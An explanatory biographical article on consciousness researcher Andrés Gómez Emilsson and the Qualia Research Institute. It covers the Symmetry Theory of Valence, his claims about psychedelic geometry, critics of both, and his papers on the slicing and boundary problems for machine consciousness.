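# Andrés Gómez Emilsson: from Stanford to the Qualia Research Institute

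## Stanford, David Pearce and the blog Qualia Computing

Andrés Gómez Emilsson (born in Mexico City in 1990) is a consciousness researcher and the president of the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small nonprofit outside academia that he founded with Michael Johnson and Romeo Stevens. People who debate AI consciousness cite his argument that digital computers, as currently built, cannot have unified experiences and therefore cannot suffer, however intelligently they behave.

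### Qualia, valence, binding and functionalism

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of pain. Scientists can measure the wavelength of red light and trace the signal from the eye, but neither account seems to include how red looks. Gómez Emilsson holds that qualia nonetheless have a structure that people can measure. He used colour as his example in *Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, a conversation with the podcaster William Joy. Every shade has a place in a three-dimensional space (white to black, blue to yellow, red to green), and the distance between two shades matches the number of just noticeable steps between them. A person can get from red to green by such steps, but as far as he knows, nobody can get from red to the smell of cinnamon that way, so he counts colour and scent as separate categories of qualia.

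Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. In *Qualia Computing at Consciousness Hacking (June 7th 2017)*, written for a talk in San Francisco, Gómez Emilsson (2017) distinguished valence from arousal, the amount of energy in an emotion. Panic and elation both have plenty of energy but differ in valence. He complained that existing research mostly measures things that accompany pleasure, such as neurotransmitters and brain regions, and never the pleasure itself.

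The binding problem is the question of how separate physical events, such as neurons firing, make up one unified experience. Someone who watches a red ball roll past uses different cells for the colour, the shape and the motion, but sees one ball. A popular proposal is that the cells fire in synchrony. The cognitive scientist Steven Lehar, whom Gómez Emilsson quotes at length, objected that synchrony only labels the pieces as belonging together. Glue must also make one object move when the other does. A sceptic can reply that a brain needs only a label to act on one ball and to report seeing one ball. Much of the later dispute is about whether that reply leaves anything unexplained.

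Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. If it is true, a silicon chip that ran the same computation as a brain would have the same experience. Gómez Emilsson regards this as the default view in much of his field. In a 2026 post on his blog Qualia Computing, *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7*, he wrote that speakers at the conferences of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness often take it for granted. He rejects it, and in *Costs of Embodiment* the first of QRI's standard arguments he lists is that digital computation does not seem able to solve the binding problem. The idea predates QRI and appears in the title of a 2015 blog post, *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind*.

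### Stanford

Biographies of Gómez Emilsson agree that he took two degrees at Stanford but differ on the first. The speaker's biography he posted on his blog in 2017 lists it as Symbolic Systems, Stanford's joint programme in computer science, philosophy, psychology and linguistics, with a concentration in artificial intelligence. The notes to Obsolete's *16*, a podcast episode with him, also give Symbolic Systems. The podcaster Agah, in *84*, described the degree as artificial intelligence and cognitive science, and Joy described it as machine learning. Symbolic Systems is the best supported, because it is the version on his own blog and the concentration in AI would explain the other versions.

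The second degree is easier to identify. It was a master's in psychology with an emphasis on computational models, according to the author biography attached to a paper by Percy and Gómez-Emilsson. Other biographies shorten this to "computational psychology". None of these biographies gives a date for either degree.

The author biography in the paper also lists him as the first-place winner of the Norway Math Olympiad, and Joy repeats this. The claim appears to rest on biographies of this kind rather than on a published list of results, so it is best taken as his own. The 2017 biography is more modest, describing him as competing "nationally and internationally" in mathematics and science olympiads.

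At Stanford he co-founded the Stanford Transhumanist Association, and according to Agah he was also its president for a time. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and involuntary suffering. The Association's main public events on record are two symposia called Advancing Humanity. The Kurzweil Library's *Advancing Humanity Symposium 2012* (2013) gives the programme for the first, which had nine speakers in three panels and was scheduled for Saturday 3 March 2012 in a chemistry auditorium. Aubrey de Grey was to speak on life extension, Marshall Brain on how robots would affect the workforce, and the Stanford bioethicist William Hurlbut on the ethics of such technologies. Each speaker was allotted 20 minutes, with half an hour for questions at the end of each panel.

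An attendee wrote up the 2013 symposium on the blog Nodus Notes. Neil Harbisson talked about living with extra senses, and Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, talked about colonising space. Gregory Stock, who had written a book on redesigning humans, asked the audience whether they would take a pill that gave them perfect fulfilment. That question is close to the one Gómez Emilsson went on to work on, but his name appears in neither the 2012 programme nor the attendee's notes, so it is unclear how much of the organising he did. Firmer evidence of his involvement in the movement dates from February 2014, when the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies listed him, with his first name misspelt, among the speakers at a conference in the East Bay (*Transhumanist Visions Conference 1*, 2014).

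In June 2017, according to his own biography, he was also working at a San Francisco company that built software for processing human language, where he devised measures of how happy, productive and ethical a firm's employees were. In the same biography, he said he hoped to set up an institute for consciousness research.

### David Pearce

Gómez Emilsson says his interest shifted from mathematics to consciousness at 16, after an unexpected "mystical experience". He told Joy that at the same age he came across the writings of David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. The two became friends while Gómez Emilsson was at Stanford. Pearce later joined QRI's advisory board and attended part of the institute's 2026 retreat.

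Pearce set out his project in *The Hedonistic Imperative*. In Gómez Emilsson's retelling, the argument starts from the claim that genes determine much of how a person feels from day to day. People who feel no pain tend to die early because they injure themselves without noticing. Others have an unusually high pain threshold but still notice damage when it matters, and they tend to be happier than average and no less kind. Since such people already occur naturally, biotechnology might be used to produce more of them, until the worst kinds of suffering become physiologically impossible. Pearce has suggested that taking drugs might be immoral in that distant future, because any drug would move people away from the best available state.

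The fortunate minority show that a person can live well with little pain, but these few genetic cases are not enough to tell whether anyone could safely give everybody the same constitution.

Pearce came to Stanford to discuss the future of consciousness with Gómez Emilsson on a panel called "Age of Reason". Gómez Emilsson wrote about the panel in *Consciousness engineering!*, a November 2014 post on Qualia Computing. The post quotes Pearce's answer to people who fear what transhumanists might bring about. He asks them to compare the worst outcome if the movement succeeds with the worst if it fails, and says that "even a substandard utopia can sound like Heaven" compared with the suffering that evolution has produced.

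Pearce also holds a metaphysical view that he calls non-materialist physicalism. Physics describes how matter behaves but not what matter is in itself. Pearce thinks the equations of physics are correct and complete, and that the stuff they describe is experience. On this view nobody has to explain how feeling arises from unfeeling matter, but someone does have to explain why the tiny experiences that make up a brain form a single mind. This is the binding problem again, and it helps explain why the problem matters so much to Gómez Emilsson. Pearce looks for the solution in quantum superpositions of neurons.

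Joy asked whether the research needs any of this, and Gómez Emilsson said no. He thinks a researcher does need to believe that consciousness is real and has a rich mathematical structure. People who think it is an illusion could in principle learn something from exotic states, but they see little reason to look. Functionalists could also study these states rigorously, though they would expect to find an algorithm where he expects a physical object described by equations. He would bet on physics producing answers faster. He seems right that mapping experience doesn't require any of this, since the shapes people see on a psychedelic are the same whatever matter turns out to be. It is harder to stay neutral about the nature of matter when making claims about which physical systems can have experiences at all.

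### The blog

The panel post is one of the earliest on *Qualia Computing*, the blog through which Gómez Emilsson first became known. The blog's archive includes the November 2014 post, and its index lists eight posts for that year, although QRI's timeline dates the blog to 2015. By 2020 there were 236 posts, of which 31 were longer than 4,000 words, including one of about 16,000. He marked 97 of the 236 as quotations or transcripts, and he quoted nobody more often than Pearce.

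The index also lists three aims for the blog. One is to catalogue the "state-space" of consciousness, meaning every possible experience, arranged in dimensions as colours are arranged in three. Another is to find the computational properties of experience, which gives the blog its name. The notes to Qualia Research Institute's podcast episode *Qualia Computing* present consciousness as useful because it lets a brain solve problems in parallel and at the speed of a travelling wave. Gómez Emilsson told Joy that a person on the psychedelic DMT (N,N-dimethyltryptamine) can sometimes watch a map fill itself in with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. He mentioned no test of this, such as timing someone on a map they had not seen before. The third aim is to "reverse engineer" valence by finding the function that takes a formal description of someone's state and returns how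 good or bad it feels.

### Wallpaper, kale and a million views

His work on psychedelic visuals shows how he goes about the first aim. In June 2016 he published Qualia Computing's *Algorithmic Reduction of Psychedelic States* (2016). Users of these drugs had already compiled long catalogues of visual effects, and he thought it unlikely that one simple molecule would set off a whole zoo of unrelated ones. So he looked for a few basic effects that would generate the others, and settled on four:

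- Sensations linger and pile up on one another.
- Textures and shapes drift.
- The mind sees familiar things, such as faces and animals, on slight evidence.
- The mind finds symmetry more easily and spreads it, so that a patch of grass repeats itself across the lawn.

He admitted that he could not yet derive everything from these. The last interested him most, and he knew of nobody who had described it in full generality. He also reported that the pull towards greater symmetry feels blissful, and wondered in passing whether symmetry and bliss were related.

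A flat pattern that repeats in two directions can look the same after it is slid, turned, reflected, or slid and reflected together. A grid of square tiles looks the same after a quarter turn, an ordinary brick wall only after a half turn, and a honeycomb after a sixth of a turn. Mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that there are exactly 17 possible combinations of these symmetries, called the wallpaper groups. Gómez Emilsson claimed that psychedelic visuals can take the form of every one.

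The evidence for this claim is thin, though he has come to state it more confidently. In June 2016 he introduced it with the word "anecdotally". That December, in *The Hyperbolic Geometry of DMT Experiences*, Gómez-Emilsson (2016) announced a confirmation from one anonymous correspondent, "researcher A", who had trained himself to name symmetries quickly. By 2022 he was using the word "empirically", but with no new measurement of the 17 groups. Telling the groups apart is difficult even on paper, since two of them differ only in whether every centre of threefold rotation lies on a mirror line. He concedes in the December essay that DMT visuals change too fast for most people to pick out such features. Someone who has learned the 17 categories and is looking for them may well assign a pattern that nearly fits to one of them, and nobody else can see the pattern to check.

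The December essay went further, arguing that on DMT the space of experience stops being flat. Specifically, it proposed that the felt distances between the things a person sees follow hyperbolic geometry, the geometry of a saddle. The angles of a triangle on a saddle add up to less than 180 degrees, and circles have more area than flat ones of the same radius. A flat circle of radius r has an area of πr², while on a hyperbolic surface of curvature −1 the area is 2π(cosh r − 1), which grows exponentially. At radius 1 the areas are about 3.1 and 3.4, and at radius 10 they are about 314 and 69,000. A surface with so much area has to ruffle to fit into ordinary space, as a kale leaf does, and many users describe ruffles, saddles and endlessly branching rooms.

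Gómez-Emilsson gave 17 reasons for the hypothesis and ranked them from weakest to strongest. The weaker ones include the popularity of the word "hyperspace" and a feeling of having become big. The strongest are a mathematician's remark that his DMT experiences did not translate into Euclidean geometry, and reports of hyperbolic tilings from an anonymous enthusiast, apparently researcher A. He offered three possible mechanisms. In the most developed one, attention feeds energy into the scene, and the energy normally drains away when the mind recognises an object or settles on a symmetrical form. On DMT, energy comes in faster than it can drain, and the surplus goes into curvature. He did not claim that anything in the brain literally becomes hyperbolic.

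According to the essay, people remember so little of the experience because they can recall only what they can rebuild in ordinary space. This explanation is ingenious, but it weakens the case for the theory because people would forget the observations that would best support it. The reports are also not independent. They came from psychedelic forums and from people who wrote to him, many of whom will have read the same authors and picked up the same words.

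Self-observation of this kind is still useful. Most people who describe a DMT experience tell a story, but Gómez Emilsson wants details of texture, such as how a dragon's scales were arranged and how fast they flickered. Descriptions this detailed can be compared, and they give laboratories something to look for. They are stronger evidence when the observer has a task with a right answer, such as reading a message that only a person on a psychedelic can see. QRI later ran a contest based on this idea. But even a careful observer's descriptions cannot reveal the mechanism in the brain, or show that a geometry that fits one person's account holds for people in general.

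Makin, Roccato and colleagues (2023), in *Symmetry Perception and Psychedelic Experience*, reviewed a century of experiments and reported that all 17 wallpaper groups activate the extrastriate cortex, a set of visual areas beyond the first stage of processing, and that the electrical response grows with the regularity of the pattern. Participants in those experiments saw the patterns on a screen. For hallucinated patterns, the reviewers had to rely on users' reports, including Gómez Emilsson's essay, and they doubted that every user passes through the stages he describes. They suggested that the same cortex can produce symmetrical images spontaneously, but nobody had yet measured whether DMT strengthens its response to symmetry.

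The essay reached its largest audience as a talk. Gómez Emilsson (2019), in *The Hyperbolic Geometry of DMT Experiences (@Harvard Science of Psychedelics Club)*, presented it to a student society at Harvard, where 3D-printed hyperbolic honeycombs went round the room. QRI uploaded the video on 5 October 2019. He added a map that places each experience by its energy and complexity, so that one could describe a trip as a path across it. The video passed a million views in May 2022, and he marked the occasion with a post on Qualia Computing, *My 2019 presentation The Hyperbolic Geometry of DMT Experiences* (2022), telling newcomers that QRI's understanding was by then "light-years ahead" of the talk. He also recalled ending the lecture with a proposal for legal retreats where physicists, mathematicians, electrical engineers and visual artists could test the models in the open.

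## Founding the Qualia Research Institute with Michael Johnson

In June 2016 Gómez Emilsson had only wondered in passing whether symmetry and bliss were related. That November another blogger, Michael Johnson, published *Principia Qualia*, a short online book that explained pleasure entirely in terms of symmetry. *PrincipiaQualia*, an article on the Qualia Research Institute's wiki, credits the book with inspiring the founding of QRI two years later. Gómez Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence*, dates the book to 2015, but the wiki's more exact date of November 2016 is probably right.

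Johnson had been writing for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money. In 2015 he published an essay on improving the quality-adjusted life year, the unit health economists use to compare treatments. He complained that people who want to reduce suffering have no precise definition of it. He set out his ideas on his blog, Opentheory, while Gómez Emilsson wrote the blog Qualia Computing.

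By 2017 the two were working together. Qualia Computing carried Johnson's essay *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017), which criticised a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering. Johnson thought the group's functionalism left it unable to define suffering in a way that could settle disagreements. Romeo Stevens joined them that year to help with research, and in December 2018 the three incorporated QRI as a tax-exempt nonprofit, as Zuckerman recounted in *Qualia Research Institute* (2021).

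The wiki's main article on the Qualia Research Institute names only Gómez Emilsson and Johnson as founders. Zuckerman's history names all three, and Gómez Emilsson spoke to Joy of "the three original co-founders". EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute* also gives three, but it relies on Zuckerman's history. Three is better supported, since the history dates from only two years after the incorporation and Gómez Emilsson agrees with it.

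### From formalism to symmetry

Johnson started from what neuroscientists knew about pleasure, which he found useful but untidy. Wanting and liking can occur separately. An addict may crave a drug that brings little enjoyment, and an advanced meditator may enjoy a great deal while wanting nothing. Pleasure centres do not always produce pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson (2020) added in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* that opioids feel good only when injected into narrow strips of those centres. Calling a region a pleasure centre also doesn't explain why activity there feels good.

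Johnson looked for a general law. His first principle was qualia formalism, the claim that for each moment of experience there is a mathematical object that describes it exactly. Every relation between parts of the experience has a counterpart in the object, and vice versa. The three-dimensional map of colours is a small piece of such a description. Johnson took the goal of finding this object from integrated information theory, which tries to compute a system's experience from the causal relations among its parts. He thought the goal was right even if the theory's mathematics proved wrong. He also held that the object has a rich structure, so a finished science of consciousness would look more like a set of equations than a long table matching brain states to feelings.

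The next principle was valence realism, the claim that how good or bad an experience feels is an objective fact that could be measured. If both principles are true, valence must correspond to some property of the mathematical object. Anyone who had the object and knew the right property could work out how good or bad the experience felt without asking the person.

Gómez-Emilsson explains the bet with two episodes from the history of science. Lightning, magnets and electric currents seemed only loosely connected until four equations described them all. Biologists, by contrast, looked for a vital essence of life and found layers of molecular machinery, with no single thing that living matter has and dead matter lacks. QRI assumes that consciousness and valence will turn out like electromagnetism. Valence is the riskier half of the bet. He gives the example of a concertgoer who is enjoying the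 music, needs the toilet and has just broken up with her boyfriend. He thinks these feelings still combine into an answer to whether she is having a good time. She may well give an answer if someone asks her, but that does not prove that there was a single quantity for her to report.

To find the right property, Johnson asked what kind of property valence is. He judged that it belongs to the whole experience rather than to a part of it, is simple, isn't built out of other properties, and matters. Symmetry has the same four features in a mathematical object, so he proposed the Symmetry Theory of Valence, which holds that an experience is pleasant to the degree that the object describing it is symmetrical.

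The match narrows the candidates but doesn't single out symmetry, since other properties, such as an object's overall size, are also global and simple. Johnson has since described the step to symmetry as an educated guess that can't be deduced from his premises. One of his other reasons for it was that some things, such as music and abstract mathematics, feel better than they have any evolutionary reason to, and these tend to be orderly. Another was the central place of symmetry in physics.

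### A chord, a chalkboard and white noise

Single shapes have symmetries, just as wallpaper patterns do. A square has eight (four rotations, including the one that does nothing, and four reflections), a rectangle that isn't square has four, and a triangle with three unequal sides has only the rotation that does nothing. An object's symmetries together form its symmetry group, and Johnson takes the size of that group as the ideal measure of its symmetry.

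Sound is a simpler example. Two pure tones at 200 and 300 vibrations a second combine into a wave that repeats every hundredth of a second, so shifting the wave by that amount leaves it unchanged. This is what Gómez Emilsson means when he calls harmony "symmetry over time". If the second tone is at 215 instead, the sound throbs 15 times a second and the wave takes a fifth of a second to repeat. White noise never repeats. Johnson uses a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise to stand for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral experience, which he labels symmetry, antisymmetry and asymmetry.

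The example also shows why symmetry is hard to measure. If the upper tone of the pleasant pair rises from 300 to 300.1 hertz, the wave takes ten seconds to repeat instead of a hundredth of a second, though a listener would hardly notice the change. A useful measure therefore has to count near-symmetry, and researchers on musical consonance have built measures that do. Johnson met the same difficulty in his 2023 restatement of the theory. Moving one point can destroy a symmetry, so large objects tend to have few symmetries, but they also tend to have more dimensions, which allow many more. He did not know which effect would be stronger in something as complicated as a human mind.

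The theory concerns the listener's experience, and the sound matters only through its effect on that experience. If two people hear the same chord and one is delighted while the other is sick of it, their experiences should differ in symmetry. On Gómez-Emilsson's account, sugar tastes good because evolution wired the nervous system so that eating it makes the experience more symmetrical, even if the sugar itself is not. Boredom makes an experience less symmetrical by adding dissonance, which keeps people from staring at a cathedral indefinitely.

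### Quantifying Bliss

Gómez Emilsson's main contribution in these years was to propose a way to test the theory without the mathematical object that represents a human experience, which nobody can yet write down. He presented the proposal in a San Francisco talk in June 2017 and quickly posted a summary, *Quantifying Bliss* (2017), on Qualia Computing so that his predictions would be on record before anyone ran the experiment.

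He had got the idea at a psychedelics conference that spring, where the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy described a way of breaking brain activity into harmonics. Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate settles into a pattern that depends on the pitch. Atasoy computed the equivalent patterns for a map of the brain's wiring. She then treated activity recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows blood flow, as a weighted sum of those patterns, much as a chord can be described by its notes and their loudness.

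Gómez Emilsson, in *Quantifying Bliss*, proposed to take that list of notes and work out how well they go together:

1. Break the scan into harmonics, and count whatever they cannot account for as noise.
2. Take every pair of harmonics and estimate how badly they clash. Two clash when their frequencies are close but different, as the tones at 200 and 215 do.
3. Add up the clashes to get the dissonance.
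4. Subtract the dissonance from all the interactions that could have occurred, and count the remainder as consonance.

The dissonance is roughly D = Σ min(pᵢ, pⱼ) · d(fᵢ, fⱼ), summed over all pairs of harmonics, where p is a harmonic's power, f is its frequency, and d is a function that falls to zero when two frequencies are far enough apart. The formula uses the smaller power in each pair because a faint note can't clash loudly. He called the result a consonance-dissonance-noise signature. Consonance should rise with pleasure, dissonance with suffering, and noise with roughly neutral feeling.

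He also predicted what various drugs would do to the signature:

| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High at all frequencies | High at all frequencies | Low |
| MDMA | High at high frequencies | Low | Low |
| SSRI antidepressants, aspirin, ibuprofen, paracetamol | Reduced | Reduced | Increased |
| Opioids in euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced, mostly at high frequencies | Slightly increased |
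| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | About the same | Reduced |

To his credit, these predictions are specific enough to test. A laboratory could give volunteers aspirin and look for the extra noise. But the method has weak points. The rule that close frequencies clash comes from hearing, where it depends largely on how the inner ear separates tones, and there is no obvious reason it should apply to harmonics of the whole brain. The method also treats whatever is left after removing noise and clashes as consonance, so a brain with little of either counts as happy by default. Gómez Emilsson said the theory could have predicted Atasoy's finding that good moods went with high-frequency harmonics, but he said so after hearing her result, and it's hard to see why symmetry alone would favour high frequencies.

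In December 2020 he presented the theory at Imperial College London's Centre for Psychedelic Research and described a more demanding test. Johnson had suggested that activating pleasure centres feels good because they work like tuning knobs, bringing the rest of the brain into harmony. If so, stimulating them while blocking the harmony should give no pleasure, and producing the harmony while they are switched off should feel good. Few rival theories would predict both results.

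He also offered evidence from introspection. He said a massage feels like smooth waves, while pain has pinch points and breaks. In lucid dreams even a plain "om" sounds gorgeous to him, and he attributes this to a more resonant brain. Someone who already believes the theory is likely to notice the breaks in a pain, so these observations are more useful for suggesting experiments than as a substitute for them.

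### The critics

In 2021 Johnson posted a short introduction to the theory on a forum for effective altruists. A neuroscientist replied that she knew of no evidence for it and asked why QRI had not done the obvious experiment of scanning people, asking how they feel and checking whether the dissonance score matches. She also asked why the institute didn't use electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp and costs far less than fMRI. Johnson answered that EEG could not locate the sources of activity precisely enough. He said QRI was analysing scans of meditators and of people on MDMA, and that he hoped to have a paper under review in about six months.

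Qualia Research Institute's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, the wiki's article on the theory, contains no such result. It lists as resources two presentations by Gómez Emilsson, a blog post by Johnson and a video about symmetry in physics. Gómez Emilsson nevertheless told Joy that the link between well-being and harmony seems "extremely obvious" in retrospect and that he knows of no deep counterexamples. The lack of known counterexamples would be stronger evidence if he and Johnson had first defined what would count as one.

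One of Johnson's proposed tests measures how far a computer can compress a recording of brain activity. Symmetrical patterns repeat themselves and take less space to store, so pleasant states should compress better. But Johnson also argued that both very good and very bad states contain little information, and Gómez-Emilsson expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly symmetrical, with a few flaws that cause terrible dissonance. If they are right, bliss and agony might compress equally well, and the test would need a separate measure of dissonance to tell them apart.

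A more basic objection is that "symmetry" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mathematical object. The same information can take many mathematical forms, some more symmetrical than others. The wiki acknowledges this but says the choice isn't arbitrary. Johnson expects that once scientists know what an experience is physically made of and where it ends, the ordinary physical description of that material may turn out to be the object. Until then, the wiki recommends whichever description is easiest to derive from brain data, and says plausible candidates are unlikely to differ much in symmetry.

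This last point is doubtful. A circle has infinitely many symmetries and an ellipse has only four, yet the two shapes are the same if all that matters is how their points connect. The symmetry found in a brain could therefore depend heavily on whether the description of it records distances or only connections, and both kinds of description are plausible. Johnson in effect promises that the theory will become exact once a complete theory of consciousness exists. It may, but until then it is a research proposal, and the wiki overstates it by calling it a "law of nature".

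*A review of Principia Qualia*, posted on LessWrong, goes further and argues that even if the proposed tests succeeded, a correlation between symmetry and pleasure would tell us little without a wider theory of consciousness. This seems too harsh. A reliable correlation would help doctors estimate pain in patients who cannot speak, whatever explained the correlation. But it would not establish Johnson's claim that pleasure *is* symmetry.

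Functionalists can accept much of this programme without accepting its physics. An algorithm is a mathematical object, so a functionalist can agree that every experience has an exact description and expect to find it in the computation. One critic compared the theory to looking for a video-game character's progress in the large-scale pattern of bits on a memory chip, where the information is present but nobody would expect it to appear as symmetry. A defender of the theory instead compared valence to the viscosity of a fluid, which depends on how the whole fluid is arranged. Neither comparison settles the dispute, which is over whether a brain is more like the chip or the fluid. Johnson has allowed that the theory could be false as a law and still describe how human brains regulate mood, and a functionalist could accept that version.

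QRI's supporters often answer such doubts by appealing to the history of science. In *Qualia Research Institute history and 2021 strategy*, a discussion on LessWrong, one of them asked a sceptic whether, before the periodic table existed, he would have told Mendeleev to stop looking for structure in matter. This is a fair defence of continuing to look, though Mendeleev had measured atomic weights to arrange and QRI had not yet published any measurements of valence.

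Gómez Emilsson is more candid about his own conversion. He says he began as a sceptic and needed about three years, along with meditation and other unusual experiences, to become convinced. Another critic objected that this asks people to believe the theory in order to understand it. That isn't quite what Gómez Emilsson said, but a theory about everyone's pleasure needs evidence that people without those experiences can check.

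### Three interns and $125,000

The institute was tiny. It took on its first three interns in May 2019, and in July one of them, Quintin Frerichs, became its first employee. In January 2020 QRI held a small fundraiser to keep paying him. Another 15 interns joined two "work sprints" that spring and summer. According to QRI, its original research appeared on the founders' two blogs until August 2020, when it began moving publication to its own website.

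By January 2021 QRI had spent about $125,000 in total, or roughly $62,500 a year. This covered Frerichs's salary, part-time pay for a colleague, interns' stipends, equipment, software and travel. The founders were evidently unpaid, since paying the core team was the first thing Zuckerman said QRI would do with more money. QRI was also short of computing power, and several analyses of fMRI data had each taken more than a week.

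QRI set out to raise $1.5 million, enough with its reserves to pay the team and three new specialists for two years. That would have meant spending about 12 times as much a year as before. It also announced a board of five advisers:

- David Pearce
- Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten
- Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI
- Robin Carhart-Harris, then head of the Imperial College centre where Gómez Emilsson had just spoken
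- Shamil Chandaria, a strategic adviser at DeepMind

The list shows that QRI could interest prominent people, though agreeing to advise an institute doesn't mean endorsing its theory of pleasure.

The fundraising came with a change of management. Andrew Zuckerman, another of the first three interns, became executive director in December 2020, and Stevens moved to an advisory role. Zuckerman had studied computer science at Harvard and co-founded a student club on the science of psychedelics, apparently the one that hosted the DMT talk in 2019. Johnson (2021), in *Introducing Andrew Zuckerman, QRI’s New Executive Director*, recalled that QRI had brought him in to make an explanatory video. By the third week, Johnson had privately chosen him to run QRI. The same announcement called QRI a "world-class research center", though it had only one full-time salary. The change left Johnson free to return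 to research, and he and Gómez Emilsson now shared the title of co-director of research.

Johnson later left QRI. He was still speaking for it in 2021 and, according to the wiki, had left before he published a paper in June 2023, but the wiki gives no exact date or reason. He went on to develop a theory he calls vasocomputation, which draws on Buddhist accounts of experience. There is no sign of a quarrel over ideas. The wiki describes most of his later work as compatible with QRI's, and its article on the Symmetry Theory of Valence cites a private conversation with him from 2024.

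## The papers with Chris Percy and the case against digital suffering

Gómez Emilsson's main co-author after Johnson was Chris Percy, a consulting researcher who had worked on artificial intelligence and on how people change careers. His biography in Percy and Gómez-Emilsson also describes him as a visiting research fellow at the University of Derby. Between late 2022 and November 2023, the two published three papers in peer-reviewed journals, mostly on ideas Gómez Emilsson had already presented on his blog or in QRI's videos.

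According to the contribution statements in the first two papers, Gómez Emilsson supplied the central idea, and Percy searched the literature for earlier versions of it and worked out many of its implications. These papers are more cautious than the blog. In them, Percy and Gómez Emilsson name rival theories, acknowledge what their arguments depend on, and describe how opponents could avoid their conclusions.

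### Slicing a computer made of water

In *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022) asked readers to imagine a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two jets collide and fall into a cup that feeds the output pipe, while a single jet shoots past the cup and drains away. Swapping the output and the drain gives an XOR gate, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Feeding an AND gate's output and a constant stream into an XOR gate makes a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both original inputs are 1. Enough NAND gates can perform any digital computation, so if running the right computation is enough for consciousness, a vast plumbing system could be conscious.

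Each pipe and gate has the same cross-section throughout its depth. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet down the middle of the whole machine, along the direction of flow, and splits every stream into two thinner streams side by side. Both halves continue the same computation but no longer affect each other. A second press withdraws the sheet, and the streams merge again. The amount of water stays the same throughout. How many minds were there before the split, and how many after?

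One answer is that one mind has become two, because there are now two computers. A second sheet, parallel to the first, would then make three minds, a third sheet would make four, and so on until the streams were too thin to flow. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". It is also unclear whether withdrawing the sheets would amount to killing someone. They compare withdrawing the sheets to giving a general anaesthetic, which few people think is wrong.

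The other answer is that there is still one mind, because both halves run the same computation. This becomes a problem if somebody slightly changes one half. If any difference creates a second mind, minds are as easy to multiply as before. If the second mind appears only when the difference passes some threshold, minds are easy to multiply at that threshold. If it appears gradually, there must be fractions of a mind, and nothing determines which half they belong to. This answer also has an odd moral consequence. If three people suffer in slightly different ways, making their states identical would leave only one sufferer, which might seem worth doing even if one of the three had to feel worse.

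A functionalist's best reply is to accept the first answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that two runs of the same computation are two experiences. Halving the thickness of a computer's wires doesn't halve what its program does. The water computer seems strange only because its builders made every part deeper than necessary. The paper appeals to an intuition that the amount of experience should be related to the amount of matter, but a functionalist has no reason to share it.

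That reply doesn't give a rule for when the two halves of each stream count as two computers, which a functionalist needs because the halves were already following the same path side by side before the slice. A sheet full of holes would make the rule hard to state. Bostrom, considering computers with unreliable duplicate parts, accepted that there can be a fraction of a subject. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't claim to have refuted anyone who accepts such results, and they note that people once found it intuitive that the Earth was at the centre of the universe.

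### Where a mind stops

The slicing paper suggests physical fields as a possible solution. Half of a field has less energy than the whole, so cutting a field in two might produce two lesser experiences instead of two copies. But the brain's electromagnetic field weakens quickly with distance and never quite reaches zero, so a theory that uses it to unify an experience must also explain what sets the experience's boundary.

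This is the boundary problem, which the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set out in detail in 1998. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, searched a database of research and found 92 papers about consciousness that mentioned the binding problem, but only five that mentioned the boundary problem. They divided it into five questions:

- Why does experience have a hard edge, at least sometimes, and not simply fade out?
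- Why is a person's experience the size of a person, when parts of the brain might have experiences of their own?
- Why does it not spread to larger groups, such as a choir singing in time?
- Why can't people slip into one another's experience?
- How do separate moments add up to someone who seems to last?

They also wanted the bounded thing to affect what the brain does, since evolution could hardly have selected it otherwise, and to do so through ordinary local physics. Finally, they wanted every observer to find the same boundaries. According to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If exact synchrony bound an experience together, those observers would also disagree about which experiences exist.

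Their candidate is topological segmentation. Topology deals with properties that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of holes in an object. They propose that lines of the brain's electromagnetic field sometimes close on themselves and seal off a pocket, as a twist seals off part of a long balloon. While the pocket lasts, energy in the same range of frequencies cannot cross its edge, and the field inside unifies whatever it contains. They treat each pocket as one experience. For illustration, they imagine one a few centimetres across that lasts a few milliseconds before another replaces it.

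The closed edge is meant to answer the question about hardness, and its topology is meant to make it the same for every observer. As for size, Gómez Emilsson and Percy accept that there may be billions of other pockets, smaller and larger, each with an experience. They call most of these "mind-dust" because their experiences would be so simple and brief. They suggest that only one pocket at a time encloses the activity of the brain's immediate memory, so only that series of pockets has a sense of continuing over time. Two people's pockets could merge in principle, but bringing the right parts of two brains close enough would probably destroy both.

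To test this, they propose mapping the electromagnetic activity of the relevant part of the brain, searching the map for closed structures, and then disrupting those structures with targeted pulses. If the theory is right, this should briefly collapse a volunteer's consciousness, while pulses elsewhere should only change its contents. The size of the structures would also help researchers choose between existing field theories, which place consciousness at scales from single ion channels to the whole brain.

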